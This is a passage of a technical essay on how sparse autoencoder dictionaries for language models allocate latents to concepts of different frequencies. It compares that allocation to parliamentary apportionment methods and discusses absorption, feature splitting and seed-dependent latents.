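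In practice, researchers increase the data more slowly than this. When Templeton and colleagues looked for the way to reach a given loss with the least compute, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until the loss stopped improving, and the number of tokens needed grew only as about *N*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *N*^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary a hundred times as wide gets only twenty times as much data, or a fifth as many tokens per latent. They note that the trend must eventually break, since the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

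The loss also doesn't reliably show whether a dictionary has trained long enough to learn rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens contributes so little to the average loss that training can appear to have converged before the dictionary has learned a latent for it.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with about 15 million alive latents, on 40 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in 15 million tokens would have occurred about 2,700 times in that run, and a once-in-a-billion concept about 40 times. The rarer concept would need 2.7 trillion tokens to occur 2,700 times. Nobody knows how many occurrences a latent needs, but a billion-latent dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens would have room for the rarer concept and only about 40 occurrences to learn it from.

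Researchers can separate the two causes by giving a dictionary as many latents as there are concepts, so that a shortage of latents can't explain why it misses some. This requires artificial activations, because nobody has a list of a real model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues ran such a test with 3,200 latents for 3,200 concepts, and the dictionaries still missed most of the rarer ones.

Their results also give a rough frequency threshold. The concepts' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each dictionary recovered exactly the most frequent concepts, the threshold was about one in 1,100 samples for TopK and about one in 35 for the other three types. The Claude rule, one over the number of latents, would put it at one in 3,200. So a dictionary can miss concepts that are much more frequent than the rule's threshold, even when it has enough latents for every concept.

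### How frequency slows learning

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why a rare concept gets so little signal and propose a remedy. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 exactly when its concept is present, but its direction **d** is still some way from the concept's true direction **d***. The resulting error occurs only on the share *p* of tokens that contain the concept, so its contribution to the average loss is

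½ *p* ‖**d** − **d***‖²

Ordinary gradient descent moves each number against the slope of the loss. The slope here is *p*(**d** − **d***), so a step of size η changes the direction by

−η *p* (**d** − **d***)

After *t* steps, the distance to the true direction is about *e*^(−η*pt*) times its starting value. A concept that is 10,000 times rarer takes 10,000 times as many steps to make the same progress. A larger η does not solve this, because it would make the directions of the most common concepts overshoot.

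Most sparse dictionaries are trained with Adam, which divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient. For a latent that fires on a share *p* of tokens, that size is roughly proportional to the square root of *p*, so dividing by it leaves an average update that shrinks with the square root of *p* instead of *p* itself. In a simplified model of Adam, Vafaii and colleagues show that a concept 10,000 times rarer than another still takes at least 100 times as long to learn.

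The natural gradient divides by a different quantity, the Fisher information. This measures how much a small change in a parameter alters the probabilities that a model assigns to its data. Changing the direction of a latent that fires on one token in a million alters the predictions for only one token in a million, so the Fisher information is also proportional to *p*. Dividing the gradient by it gives the update

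−η (**d** − **d***)

The frequency has disappeared, and the distance shrinks by *e*^(−η*t*) for rare and common concepts alike.

Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a whole dictionary under two main conditions. First, the update must hold fixed the activations inferred for the current batch of data. Second, the method's prior expectations about which latents fire, singly and in pairs, must match those activations on average. Two latents that often fire together would violate the second condition even if the prior had each one's firing rate right. An approximate match gives a weaker guarantee, with a lower minimum speed.

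These conditions limit the equal-speed result to a single update on a given batch. In the language-model experiments, a batch contains 4,096 tokens, so a concept that occurs once per million tokens is absent from about 243 batches out of 244. A natural gradient makes better use of the one batch that contains the concept, but it doesn't supply the examples missing from the others.

BeFOND, the method built on this idea, has no encoder. For each input, it starts from a prior guess about which latents are on and revises the guess repeatedly, letting latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. The researchers illustrate this with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, although the lawn looks the same. They prove that the usual kind of encoder, which compares the input with one fixed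 direction per latent, generally cannot compute the probability that each latent is on exactly. BeFOND differs from an ordinary SAE in how it learns directions and in how it decides which latents are on, and either change could help with rare concepts.

### A test with room for every concept

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with 16,384 concepts. Each activation is a list of 768 numbers, the sum of the directions of the concepts present, which number about 34 on average. The most common concept occurs in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. To make the data more realistic, they arranged 10,880 of the concepts in 128 family trees. A concept such as "golden retriever" can occur only when its parent, "dog", does, and concepts with the same parent never occur together.

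The benchmark's directions overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, so it imitates how crowded a real model is. It doesn't imitate how rare a real model's concepts are, because even its rarest concept occurs once in 2,000 samples, or about 100,000 times in a standard training run of 200 million samples.

These frequencies show that the Claude threshold does not apply to all dictionaries. In the benchmark's standard setting, a dictionary has 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, and every concept has a frequency above 1/4,096. Under the rule, every concept would have a better than even chance of getting a latent, but there are only enough latents for a quarter of them. The threshold for Claude presumably depends on how its concepts' frequencies are distributed, so it could differ for a model or layer with a different distribution.

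Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that very rare concepts are hard to learn, but they report average scores and do not break down the dictionaries' results by frequency. The standard setting would also make it hard to tell whether a concept was missed because it was rare or because the dictionary was too small, since it lacks room for three quarters of the concepts. Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage by training dictionaries with 16,384 latents. They matched latents to concepts one to one and scored how well each latent detected its concept using F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with misses and false alarms. They also averaged F1 separately over the rarest quarter of concepts.

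| Dictionary | F1, all concepts | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with strength penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 or 1 |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that shares the firing budget across a batch, and Matryoshka dictionaries train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the input by itself. All the ordinary SAEs in the table did clearly worse on the rare quarter than overall. They had a latent available for every concept, and each concept occurred many thousands of times, so neither a shortage of latents nor a lack of examples can explain the gap.

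Dead latents can turn a training problem into a capacity problem. About half of the JumpReLU dictionary was dead by the end of training, so although it started with enough latents for every concept, it ended with enough for only half of them. Vafaii and colleagues retrained three of the baselines with new sparsity settings, a gentler end to training and measures to keep latents alive. Scores on the rare quarter rose from about 0.19 to 0.73 for JumpReLU, from 0.30 to 0.59 for BatchTopK and from about 0.41 to 0.85 for Matryoshka. These figures come from one run each, but they suggest that much of the original failure came from the training recipe, and that BeFOND's lead over a well-tuned SAE is much smaller than its lead over a plain one.

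Matching Pursuit complicates the explanation further. It picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Without natural gradients, it scored 0.824 on the rare quarter, higher than its own average over all concepts, so better inference alone can apparently help a great deal with rare concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that the same method recovered concepts poorly with 4,096 latents, where it lowered the reconstruction error by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Its success here may depend on having a latent for every concept.

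The clearest evidence for the learning rule comes from variants of BeFOND. One variant kept the natural gradient for inference but learned its directions with ordinary gradients, and another used ordinary gradients for both. After 1,000 updates, the full method scored 0.28 on the rare quarter, more than either variant reached after 100,000. The researchers tuned each version separately, so their other settings also differ, but a hundredfold difference in updates is hard to attribute to tuning.

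Natural gradients change how fast a dictionary learns, but not its width or where its loss is lowest. If a dictionary has too few latents, the best allocation still omits the concepts that would lower the average loss least. Vafaii and colleagues also ran BeFOND with 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts. The latents' directions matched true concepts more closely than those of the best baseline, with an average similarity of 0.81 against 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. But at one latent per concept, three quarters of the concepts still had no latent.

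### Results on a language model

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens of text and widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. They tested how well the best single latent could classify text in 113 tasks. As the dictionary grew, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries gained only about 0.6 percentage points and ended at 77.3% and 77.4%. When the classifier could use five latents, the methods were nearly equal, and at the largest width BeFOND reached 81.7% and BatchTopK 81.4%.

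The advantage was larger in an intervention test. In this test, researchers change latents to alter one fact the model represents about an entity, such as a city's country, and check whether other facts about the entity stay the same. At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748.

BeFOND needed only about 6 million tokens to match the single-latent accuracy of the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width, which Google DeepMind had trained on 8 billion. But BatchTopK and Matryoshka also reached about the same accuracy with 50 million tokens. Extra data evidently improves accuracy on this test very little, so much of BeFOND's reduction in data may have nothing to do with natural gradients. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

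None of these scores is broken down by concept frequency, and the training run was too short to provide much evidence about very rare concepts. In 50 million tokens, a concept at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary would occur about four times. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have about a 5% chance of appearing at all.

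## Which seat-sharing rule does a dictionary resemble?

Sharing out latents among concepts closely resembles apportionment, the division of a fixed number of identical items among claimants of different sizes. The items are usually seats in a parliament, and the claimants are states or parties. *The Theory of Apportionment* (Balinski and Young, 1980) lists other uses, such as assigning judges to districts or making rounded percentages add up to 100, and the same authors' book *Fair Representation* (1982) develops the theory at length. The rule that gives each latent to the concept where it lowers the loss most has the same form as the rule for the US House of Representatives, but without the House's guarantee of at least one seat per state, so a concept can end up with no latents.

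### Quotas, remainders and divisors

A state's quota is its fraction of the total population multiplied by the number of seats. Quotas are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them may not give the right total. In Balinski and Young's example, six states with a combined population of 100,000 share 36 seats, but rounding each quota to the nearest whole number fills only 35.

Alexander Hamilton's method gives each state the whole part of its quota, then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. In the example, the whole parts add up to 34, which leaves two seats for the states with quotas of 9.99 and 3.32. This keeps every state within one seat of its quota, but a state can lose a seat when the house grows. The state with 9,225 people gets four seats in a house of 37 but only three in a house of 38, because all four larger states now have larger fractions. This is called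 the Alabama paradox, and a method that never produces it has house monotonicity.

Divisor methods avoid the paradox by handing out seats one at a time. Each seat goes to the state with the largest value of *p*/*d*(*n*), where *p* is its population, *n* is the number of seats it already has, and *d*(*n*) is a divisor that grows with *n*. An equivalent procedure divides all the populations by one number, rounds the results, and adjusts that number until the total is right. In that version, *d*(*n*) is the point between *n* and *n* + 1 where rounding switches from down to up. Adams's method always rounds up, Jefferson's always rounds down, and Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number. The Huntington-Hill method switches at the geometric mean of *n* and *n* + 1, and Dean's at their harmonic mean.

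| Population | Quota | Adams | Dean | Huntington-Hill | Webster | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Divisor d(n)* | | *n* | *n*(*n*+1)/(*n*+½) | √(*n*(*n*+1)) | *n*+½ | *n*+1 |
| 27,744 | 9.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 25,178 | 9.06 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 19,951 | 7.18 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 14,610 | 5.26 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9,225 | 3.32 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3,292 | 1.19 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

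The five methods differ in only one seat. Adams's method gives it to the smallest state, Jefferson's gives it to the largest, and the others give it to states in between. When a method's first few divisors are small, a state needs fewer people to win its first seats, which helps small states. Kóczy and Sziklai (2026), in *One Man, One Vote, One Price*, prove that for all divisors of the form *n* + *x*, a smaller *x* favours small claimants more. They also recount that the US House began with Jefferson's method, moved to Webster's, Hamilton's and Webster's again, and has used Huntington-Hill since 1941.

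### The impossibility theorem

Jefferson's method gives the largest state in the example 11 seats, although its quota is just under 10. This breaks the quota rule, which requires every state to get its quota rounded either down or up (Tufts University lecture notes, 2018). Hamilton's method always satisfies the quota rule but can produce the Alabama paradox.

Balinski and Young proved that no method can always satisfy the quota rule and also respond sensibly when populations change. Responding sensibly means, roughly, that a growing state never loses a seat to a shrinking one. According to the American Mathematical Society's summary, a method that responds sensibly must be a divisor method, and no divisor method keeps every state within its quota in every case. Balinski and Young had devised a method that satisfies the quota rule and has house monotonicity, but they rejected it because it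 doesn't respond sensibly to population changes.

### The training rule in the same form

In Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, the next latent goes to the concept with the largest *p*[*L*(*n*) − *L*(*n* + 1)], which is the concept's frequency times the loss that one more latent would remove. If we write *D*(*n*) for 1/[*L*(*n*) − *L*(*n* + 1)], this becomes *p*/*D*(*n*), the quantity a divisor method uses to assign the next seat, with frequency in place of population. Michaud and colleagues do not mention apportionment, but the comparison follows from their formula.

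Balinski and Young require a divisor to lie between *n* and *n* + 1, but *D*(*n*) usually grows faster. For the loss curve *L*(*n*) = *n*^−β, it grows roughly as *n*^(1+β). Raising every *p*/*D*(*n*) to the power 1/(1+β) corrects for this without changing which concept has the largest value. The result is a divisor method applied to *p*^(1/(1+β)) instead of *p*.

By the mean value theorem, the drop in *n*^−β between *n* and *n* + 1 equals β*m*^−(1+β) for some *m* between the two. This *m* is the method's divisor, so it satisfies Balinski and Young's condition that the divisor lie between *n* and *n* + 1. In this model, the allocation is degressive because the exponent 1/(1+β) compresses the differences in frequency before the divisor method starts. If β is 1, the method uses the square roots of the frequencies.

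A second latent adds nothing for an all-or-nothing concept, so *D*(1) is infinite. The equivalent parliament would give its *N* seats to the *N* most populous states, one each.

### A link through survey sampling

Statisticians have already connected the case β = 1 to the US House, although their subject was sampling. A survey may divide a population into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Suppose stratum *i* has *M*ᵢ members, and the quantity being measured has standard deviation *S*ᵢ within it. With *n*ᵢ people sampled from each stratum, the variance of the estimated total is

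Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ*S*ᵢ)²/*n*ᵢ

minus a constant. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that this is smallest when the sample sizes are proportional to *M*ᵢ*S*ᵢ. But those sizes are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them doesn't always give the best whole-number sample.

Wright (2012), in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions*, found that the exact whole-number solution is equivalent to Huntington-Hill, which is also known as the method of equal proportions. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, sets out the derivation. It rests on the identity

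1/*n* = 1 − 1/(1·2) − 1/(2·3) − … − 1/((*n* − 1)*n*)

Sampling one more person from a stratum that already has *n* therefore lowers the variance by (*MS*)²/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The best sample starts with one person from each stratum and then repeatedly adds a person from whichever stratum gives the largest reduction. Ranking the reductions gives the same order as ranking their square roots, *MS*/√(*n*(*n* + 1)), so this procedure is the Huntington-Hill rule with *MS* as the population.

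In Wright's example, three strata have *MS* values of 470, 366 and 164 and share a sample of ten. Neyman's formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. Rounding these by largest remainders gives 5, 4 and 1, with a variance of 97,013. Huntington-Hill gives 4, 4 and 2, with a variance of 94,610.

*Optimal Multi-Wave Sampling for Regression Modelling in Two-Phase Designs* (Chen and Lumley, 2020) also notes the equivalence. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) builds on it to evaluate machine-learning models when labels are expensive. Its strata are groups of inputs, and the method has to estimate each group's variance as the labels come in.

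These papers do not discuss sparse dictionaries, but their result applies if we replace (*M*ᵢ*S*ᵢ)² with *p*ᵢ. The sum then becomes Σᵢ *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, which is a dictionary's average loss when *L*(*n*) = 1/*n*. Huntington-Hill with √*p*ᵢ as the populations therefore minimizes this loss. The square root appears because the loss is linear in a concept's frequency, while the variance depends on the square of a stratum's size.

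Balinski and Young's account of Huntington-Hill leads to the same conclusion. They report that the method minimizes Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ − *P*/*h*)², where *P* is the total population and *h* the number of seats. This sum measures how far each state's average district population is from the national average. Multiplying out the square leaves Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ minus a constant, so replacing each population with its square root again gives Σᵢ *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ.

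### No guaranteed first latent

The loss curve 1/*n* is infinite when *n* is zero. This makes sense for a survey, which cannot estimate the total for a stratum it never samples, so Wright's procedure starts by giving every stratum one unit. Morikawa and colleagues point out that apportionment has the same convention. In the Huntington-Hill method, the divisor *d*(0) is zero, so every state has infinite priority for its first seat.

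Leaving a concept out of a dictionary adds a finite amount of reconstruction error, on the tokens where the concept occurs. Michaud and colleagues' curve *n*^−β is also infinite at zero latents, so if latents were allocated in whole numbers, every concept would have to get at least one. They avoid this by treating *n* as continuous and ending the list of discovered concepts where the formula gives about one latent.

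The curve *L*(*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1) starts more realistically, because its loss without any latents is 1. Adding a latent then reduces the loss by *p*/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), so the divisor for √*p* is √((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). This is the Huntington-Hill divisor shifted by one place, so the first latent has the same divisor, √2, as a second seat under Huntington-Hill.

| Rule | Divisor for 1st seat | 2nd | 3rd |
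|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Huntington-Hill | 0 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Webster | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Jefferson | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dictionary with *L*(*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1) | 1.41 | 2.45 | 3.46 |

We get exactly the same allocation if we add one latent to the total for each concept, share out all the latents by Huntington-Hill on √*p*, and then take one back from every concept. Concepts that received only the one latent that Huntington-Hill guarantees end up with none.

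Kóczy and Sziklai interpret divisor methods as markets in which states exchange their populations for seats, at a fixed number of people per seat. Under Jefferson's method, a state gets as many seats as its population covers at that rate. A divisor of *n* + *x* gives every state some free credit if *x* is below 1 and starts every state in debt if *x* is above 1. The dictionary's divisor is always slightly below *n* + 1.5, so each concept starts with a debt of about half of what one latent requires. This debt makes little difference to a common concept but may leave a rare one with no latents.

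Balinski and Young exclude divisors above *n* + 1 from their definition because they require a method to choose a perfectly proportional division whenever one exists, and a rule with larger divisors can fail to do so. Suppose one concept is 25 times as common as another, so that the square roots of their frequencies are in the ratio 5 to 1. Six latents could be split exactly 5 to 1, but the dictionary gives all six to the common concept. If the rare concept's frequency is 1, its first latent would lower the loss by 0.5, whereas the common concept's sixth lowers it by 25/42, or about 0.6.

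The threshold a concept must meet to get its first latent depends on how much that latent reduces the loss. If *L*(*n*) = 1/(2*n* + 1), the first latent removes two thirds of the loss instead of half. The divisor is then √((*n* + ½)(*n* + 1½)), which favors rare concepts slightly more than Jefferson's does. But some threshold remains as long as the loss without any latents is finite.

### Four concepts and 198 latents

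The earlier example had four concepts, A, B, C and D, which occur 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 1 times per million tokens. The table shows how different rules divide 198 latents among them, and the resulting loss if *L*(*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1).

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Loss per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 178.36 | 17.84 | 1.78 | 0.02 | – |
| Hamilton | 178 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 143 |
| Jefferson | 179 or 180 | 18 or 17 | 1 | 0 | 159 or 162 |
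| Huntington-Hill | 177 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 143 |
| Huntington-Hill on √*p* | 139 | 44 | 14 | 1 | 101 |
| Best dictionary | 140 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 101 |

Jefferson's method produces an exact tie for the last latent, and Webster's gives the same result as Hamilton's. The best dictionary is far from all the proportional allocations. For instance, it gives C 13 latents, though C's quota is less than two. Sharing the latents in proportion to frequency would raise the loss by at least 40%.

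The parliamentary methods that don't guarantee a seat also need a much larger house before D gets one. Webster's method would first give D a seat in a house of about 5,550, and Jefferson's in one of about 11,100. The dictionary has the highest threshold for a first share of all these rules, but D gets a latent when the dictionary has only 198, because the square root reduces A's advantage over D from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

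That result depends on the loss curve. The curve (*n* + 1)^−0.05 flattens about as slowly as the one Michaud and colleagues measured on high-dimensional spheres. With this curve, common concepts get latents almost in proportion to their frequency, and D gets none until the dictionary has about 10,400 latents.

Smaller dictionaries show the effect of the missing guarantee more clearly. With 100 latents, Huntington-Hill on √*p* gives 70, 22, 7 and 1 to A, B, C and D, while the best dictionary gives them 72, 22, 6 and 0. With ten latents, the allocations are 6, 2, 1 and 1 with the guarantee and 8, 2, 0 and 0 without it. At this size, the guarantee raises the loss by 17%, from 1,545 to 1,812 per million tokens.

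If *L*(*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1), a concept whose frequency is *f* times the minimum needed for a first latent gets *n* latents, where *n* is the largest whole number for which *n*(*n* + 1) ≤ 2*f*. This gives one latent at the minimum, 13 at 100 times the minimum and 140 at 10,000 times. A concept exactly at the minimum therefore gets the most latents per occurrence, while one just below it gets none.

### Guarantees and thresholds in real parliaments

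The US Constitution entitles every state to at least one seat in the House, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but small states can still be represented very unequally. Kóczy and Sziklai compare Delaware, which has one representative for 990,837 people, with Montana, which has two, each serving an average of 542,704. Montana has only about 10% more people than Delaware. In a dictionary, an equally small difference in frequency can decide whether a concept gets one latent or none.

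In 1976, the nine member countries of the European Parliament agreed on a seat allocation that was degressive but included a minimum guarantee. Balinski and Young report that seats were supposed to follow population, but no country could have fewer than before. After negotiation, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and France each got 81 of the 410 seats, and Luxembourg got six. In strict proportion, Germany would have had 98 and Luxembourg about half a seat. Like a dictionary, the Parliament gave its largest members less than a proportional share, but unlike a dictionary, it guaranteed its smallest member a minimum.

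A dictionary's threshold works differently from an electoral threshold. In Germany, a party generally needs 5% of the vote to share in the party-list seats. A party that just passes the threshold gets its full share, which would be about 30 seats in a parliament of 600, whereas a concept that just passes a dictionary's threshold gets a single latent. The dictionary's threshold also falls as the dictionary gets wider, while Germany's stays at 5% however many seats the parliament has.

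In principle, we could add a minimum guarantee to the rule for latents. Wright shows that if some strata need a minimum sample, the best method is to fill those minimums first and then allocate the rest in the usual order. In his example, requiring at least two people from the second stratum and three from the third changes the samples from 4, 4 and 2 to 4, 3 and 3, and raises the variance by about 7%. Doing the same for a dictionary would require a list of the model's concepts, which nobody has.

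### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike states, which exist before seats are allocated, the concepts that a dictionary separates depend partly on its width. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary cannot keep a latent that fires only when another, broader latent fires, unless the two have the same direction. If one latent fires on all dogs and another only on labradors, some change to the dictionary will lower the loss. The result is either feature splitting, with a latent for each breed, or absorption, with a "dog" latent that no longer fires on labradors. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of this condition among 14 million pairs of latents when the text resembled the training data.

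The list of concepts affects the calculation because splitting a concept increases its total claim under a square-root rule. If we count a concept of frequency *p* as two equally common halves, their combined claim is 2√(*p*/2), about 41% more than √*p*. Under a proportional rule, splitting would not change the total. But how we list the concepts cannot change which dictionary has the lowest loss, so the whole concept and its halves cannot all have the loss curve 1/(*n* + 1). Predicting the number of latents therefore requires both the right list and a measured loss curve for each concept.

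A seat also belongs to only one state, whereas a latent can serve several concepts. Latents that blend concepts appeared in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, and Dorrell identifies a case where this is unavoidable. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the direction of the "dog" latent must include part of what distinguishes labradors. But the dictionary can leave out a concept entirely if the concept still varies widely whenever any given latent is off. A rare concept unrelated to any common one is therefore probably at greater risk of being left out than a rare subtype of a common concept.

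Balinski and Young treat symmetry, which means that only a state's population should affect its seats, as a basic requirement of any acceptable method. Dictionaries aren't symmetric in this sense, because a concept's shape and strength also affect how many latents it gets. A circle can use many latents, while an equally common concept with a single direction can use only one.

States get seats in proportion to population because each person has an equal claim to be represented. Frequency matters in a dictionary only because training averages the loss over tokens, so a concept that gets fewer latents than its quota has not been treated unfairly. The impossibility theorem doesn't create a dilemma for dictionaries either, since they aren't trained to produce proportional shares. An auditor who wants a latent for a rare concept has to argue from the harm of missing it, because the concept's share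 of the tokens would justify almost no capacity.

Finally, a parliament follows its rule exactly, whereas training only approximates the best allocation. Under the rule, a concept never gets fewer latents in a wider dictionary, a property called house monotonicity. Trained dictionaries may not have this property, because researchers usually train each one separately from a random start.

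## Can a larger dictionary lose a concept that a smaller one had?

After the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the US Census Office used Hamilton's method to calculate each state's seats for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama got eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. The extra seat raised every quota by the same percentage, so larger quotas gained more in absolute terms. Illinois went from 18.640 to 18.702, Texas from 9.640 to 9.672, and Alabama only from 7.646 to 7.671. Alabama's fraction had been the largest of the three and was now the smallest, so Illinois and Texas each gained a seat and Alabama lost one.

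A rule that gives each new latent to the concept where it lowers the loss most cannot produce the Alabama paradox, in which a concept would lose latents when the dictionary grows, because the rule only adds latents to the existing allocation. But a larger real dictionary may still lose a concept that a smaller one had, because one concept can be a special case of another and two training runs can end with different latents.

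### How a new latent takes cases from an old one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the word "short", which always starts with S, to explain why specific latents absorb cases from general ones. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. A dictionary with latents for both could reconstruct the word by firing both at strength 1, for a total of 2. Or the "short" latent could point halfway between the two directions and fire alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. It also uses one latent instead of two, which leaves a TopK dictionary, where the number of active latents is limited, free to use another latent elsewhere. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

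An experiment on artificial activations with four concepts and four latents confirmed this. When the concepts occurred independently, each got a perfect latent. When one concept could occur only alongside a broader one, the broader concept's latent stopped firing whenever the narrower concept was present. The dictionary had enough latents for every concept, so a shortage of latents did not cause the missed firings.

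Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using first letters, because the right answer is known for every word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and found the latent that best matched it. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the latent for S did fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name the letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect if the S part was first removed from its direction.

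They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those where fewer latents fired per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where none of the letter's own latents fire and a single other latent clearly replaces them. Wider dictionaries presumably have more absorption because they have more latents for individual words, each of which can fire in place of a letter's latent. Absorption is the closest a dictionary comes to Alabama's loss, although the general concept usually loses some of its cases rather than its whole latent.

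### When a general concept has no latent of its own

Splitting can remove the general latent altogether. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report a case in GPT-2 small that resembles how the San Francisco latent split in the work of Templeton and colleagues. A dictionary of 768 latents had one latent for weekdays, and a dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the separate latents' directions.

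Splitting a concept among several latents does little harm if they are easy to find. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Using both identified the letter much better than using either alone, so anyone who knows about both latents can still detect the letter.

A concept that has been split across several latents is harder to reassemble when each latent also combines it with other concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one has to fire. This lowers the sparsity penalty, but the larger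 dictionary no longer has a latent for "blue" or "square".

To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the latent directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. The second dictionary split the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy and Germany, among others. These parts resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the model. A general concept can therefore lose its own latent but remain as a part of more specific ones. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the larger dictionary's latents may contain information that the parts miss.

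### The effect of the random start

A concept can also disappear for reasons unrelated to width. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. For a latent to count as shared, it had to be paired with the same partner when the researchers matched encoder directions and when they matched decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

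More training runs recover some of the missing latents, but slowly. The researchers trained nine dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M. About 35% of the latents in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So if a small dictionary has a latent that a larger one lacks, a second small dictionary might lack it too. Researchers would need several training runs at each size to show that the difference in size caused the loss.

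How often a latent fires is a poor guide to whether it will reappear in another dictionary, except for the rarest and most common latents. The latents that fired least often in a sample of 10 million tokens had no counterpart in any other dictionary, while those that fired most often had one in all eight. Between these extremes, many latents with no counterpart fired more often than latents found in every dictionary.

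The overlap also depends on how the dictionary was trained. It fell as dictionaries grew wider and rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from ending training too early. It was higher for ReLU dictionaries with a strength penalty than for TopK ones. Letting more latents fire on each token reduces absorption, but it also reduced the overlap.

### What survives as dictionaries grow

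Stitching, which inserts a larger dictionary's latents into a smaller one, also gives a rough count of the new latents. When Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure"; the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary were for words such as "surely" and "protect". When latents were added to the smaller dictionary one at a time, 628 of the unmatched ones lowered the reconstruction error, while 598 of the 879 matched ones raised it.

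These figures don't show that the larger dictionary kept everything the smaller one had, because several latents in the larger dictionary can match the same latent in the smaller one while other latents in the smaller one have no match.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested this other direction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their theory assumes that a model builds each representation from a few concepts, which they call atoms, drawn from a fixed list. A dictionary too small for all the atoms should recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should recover those and some rarer ones. If so, dictionaries would have something like house monotonicity.

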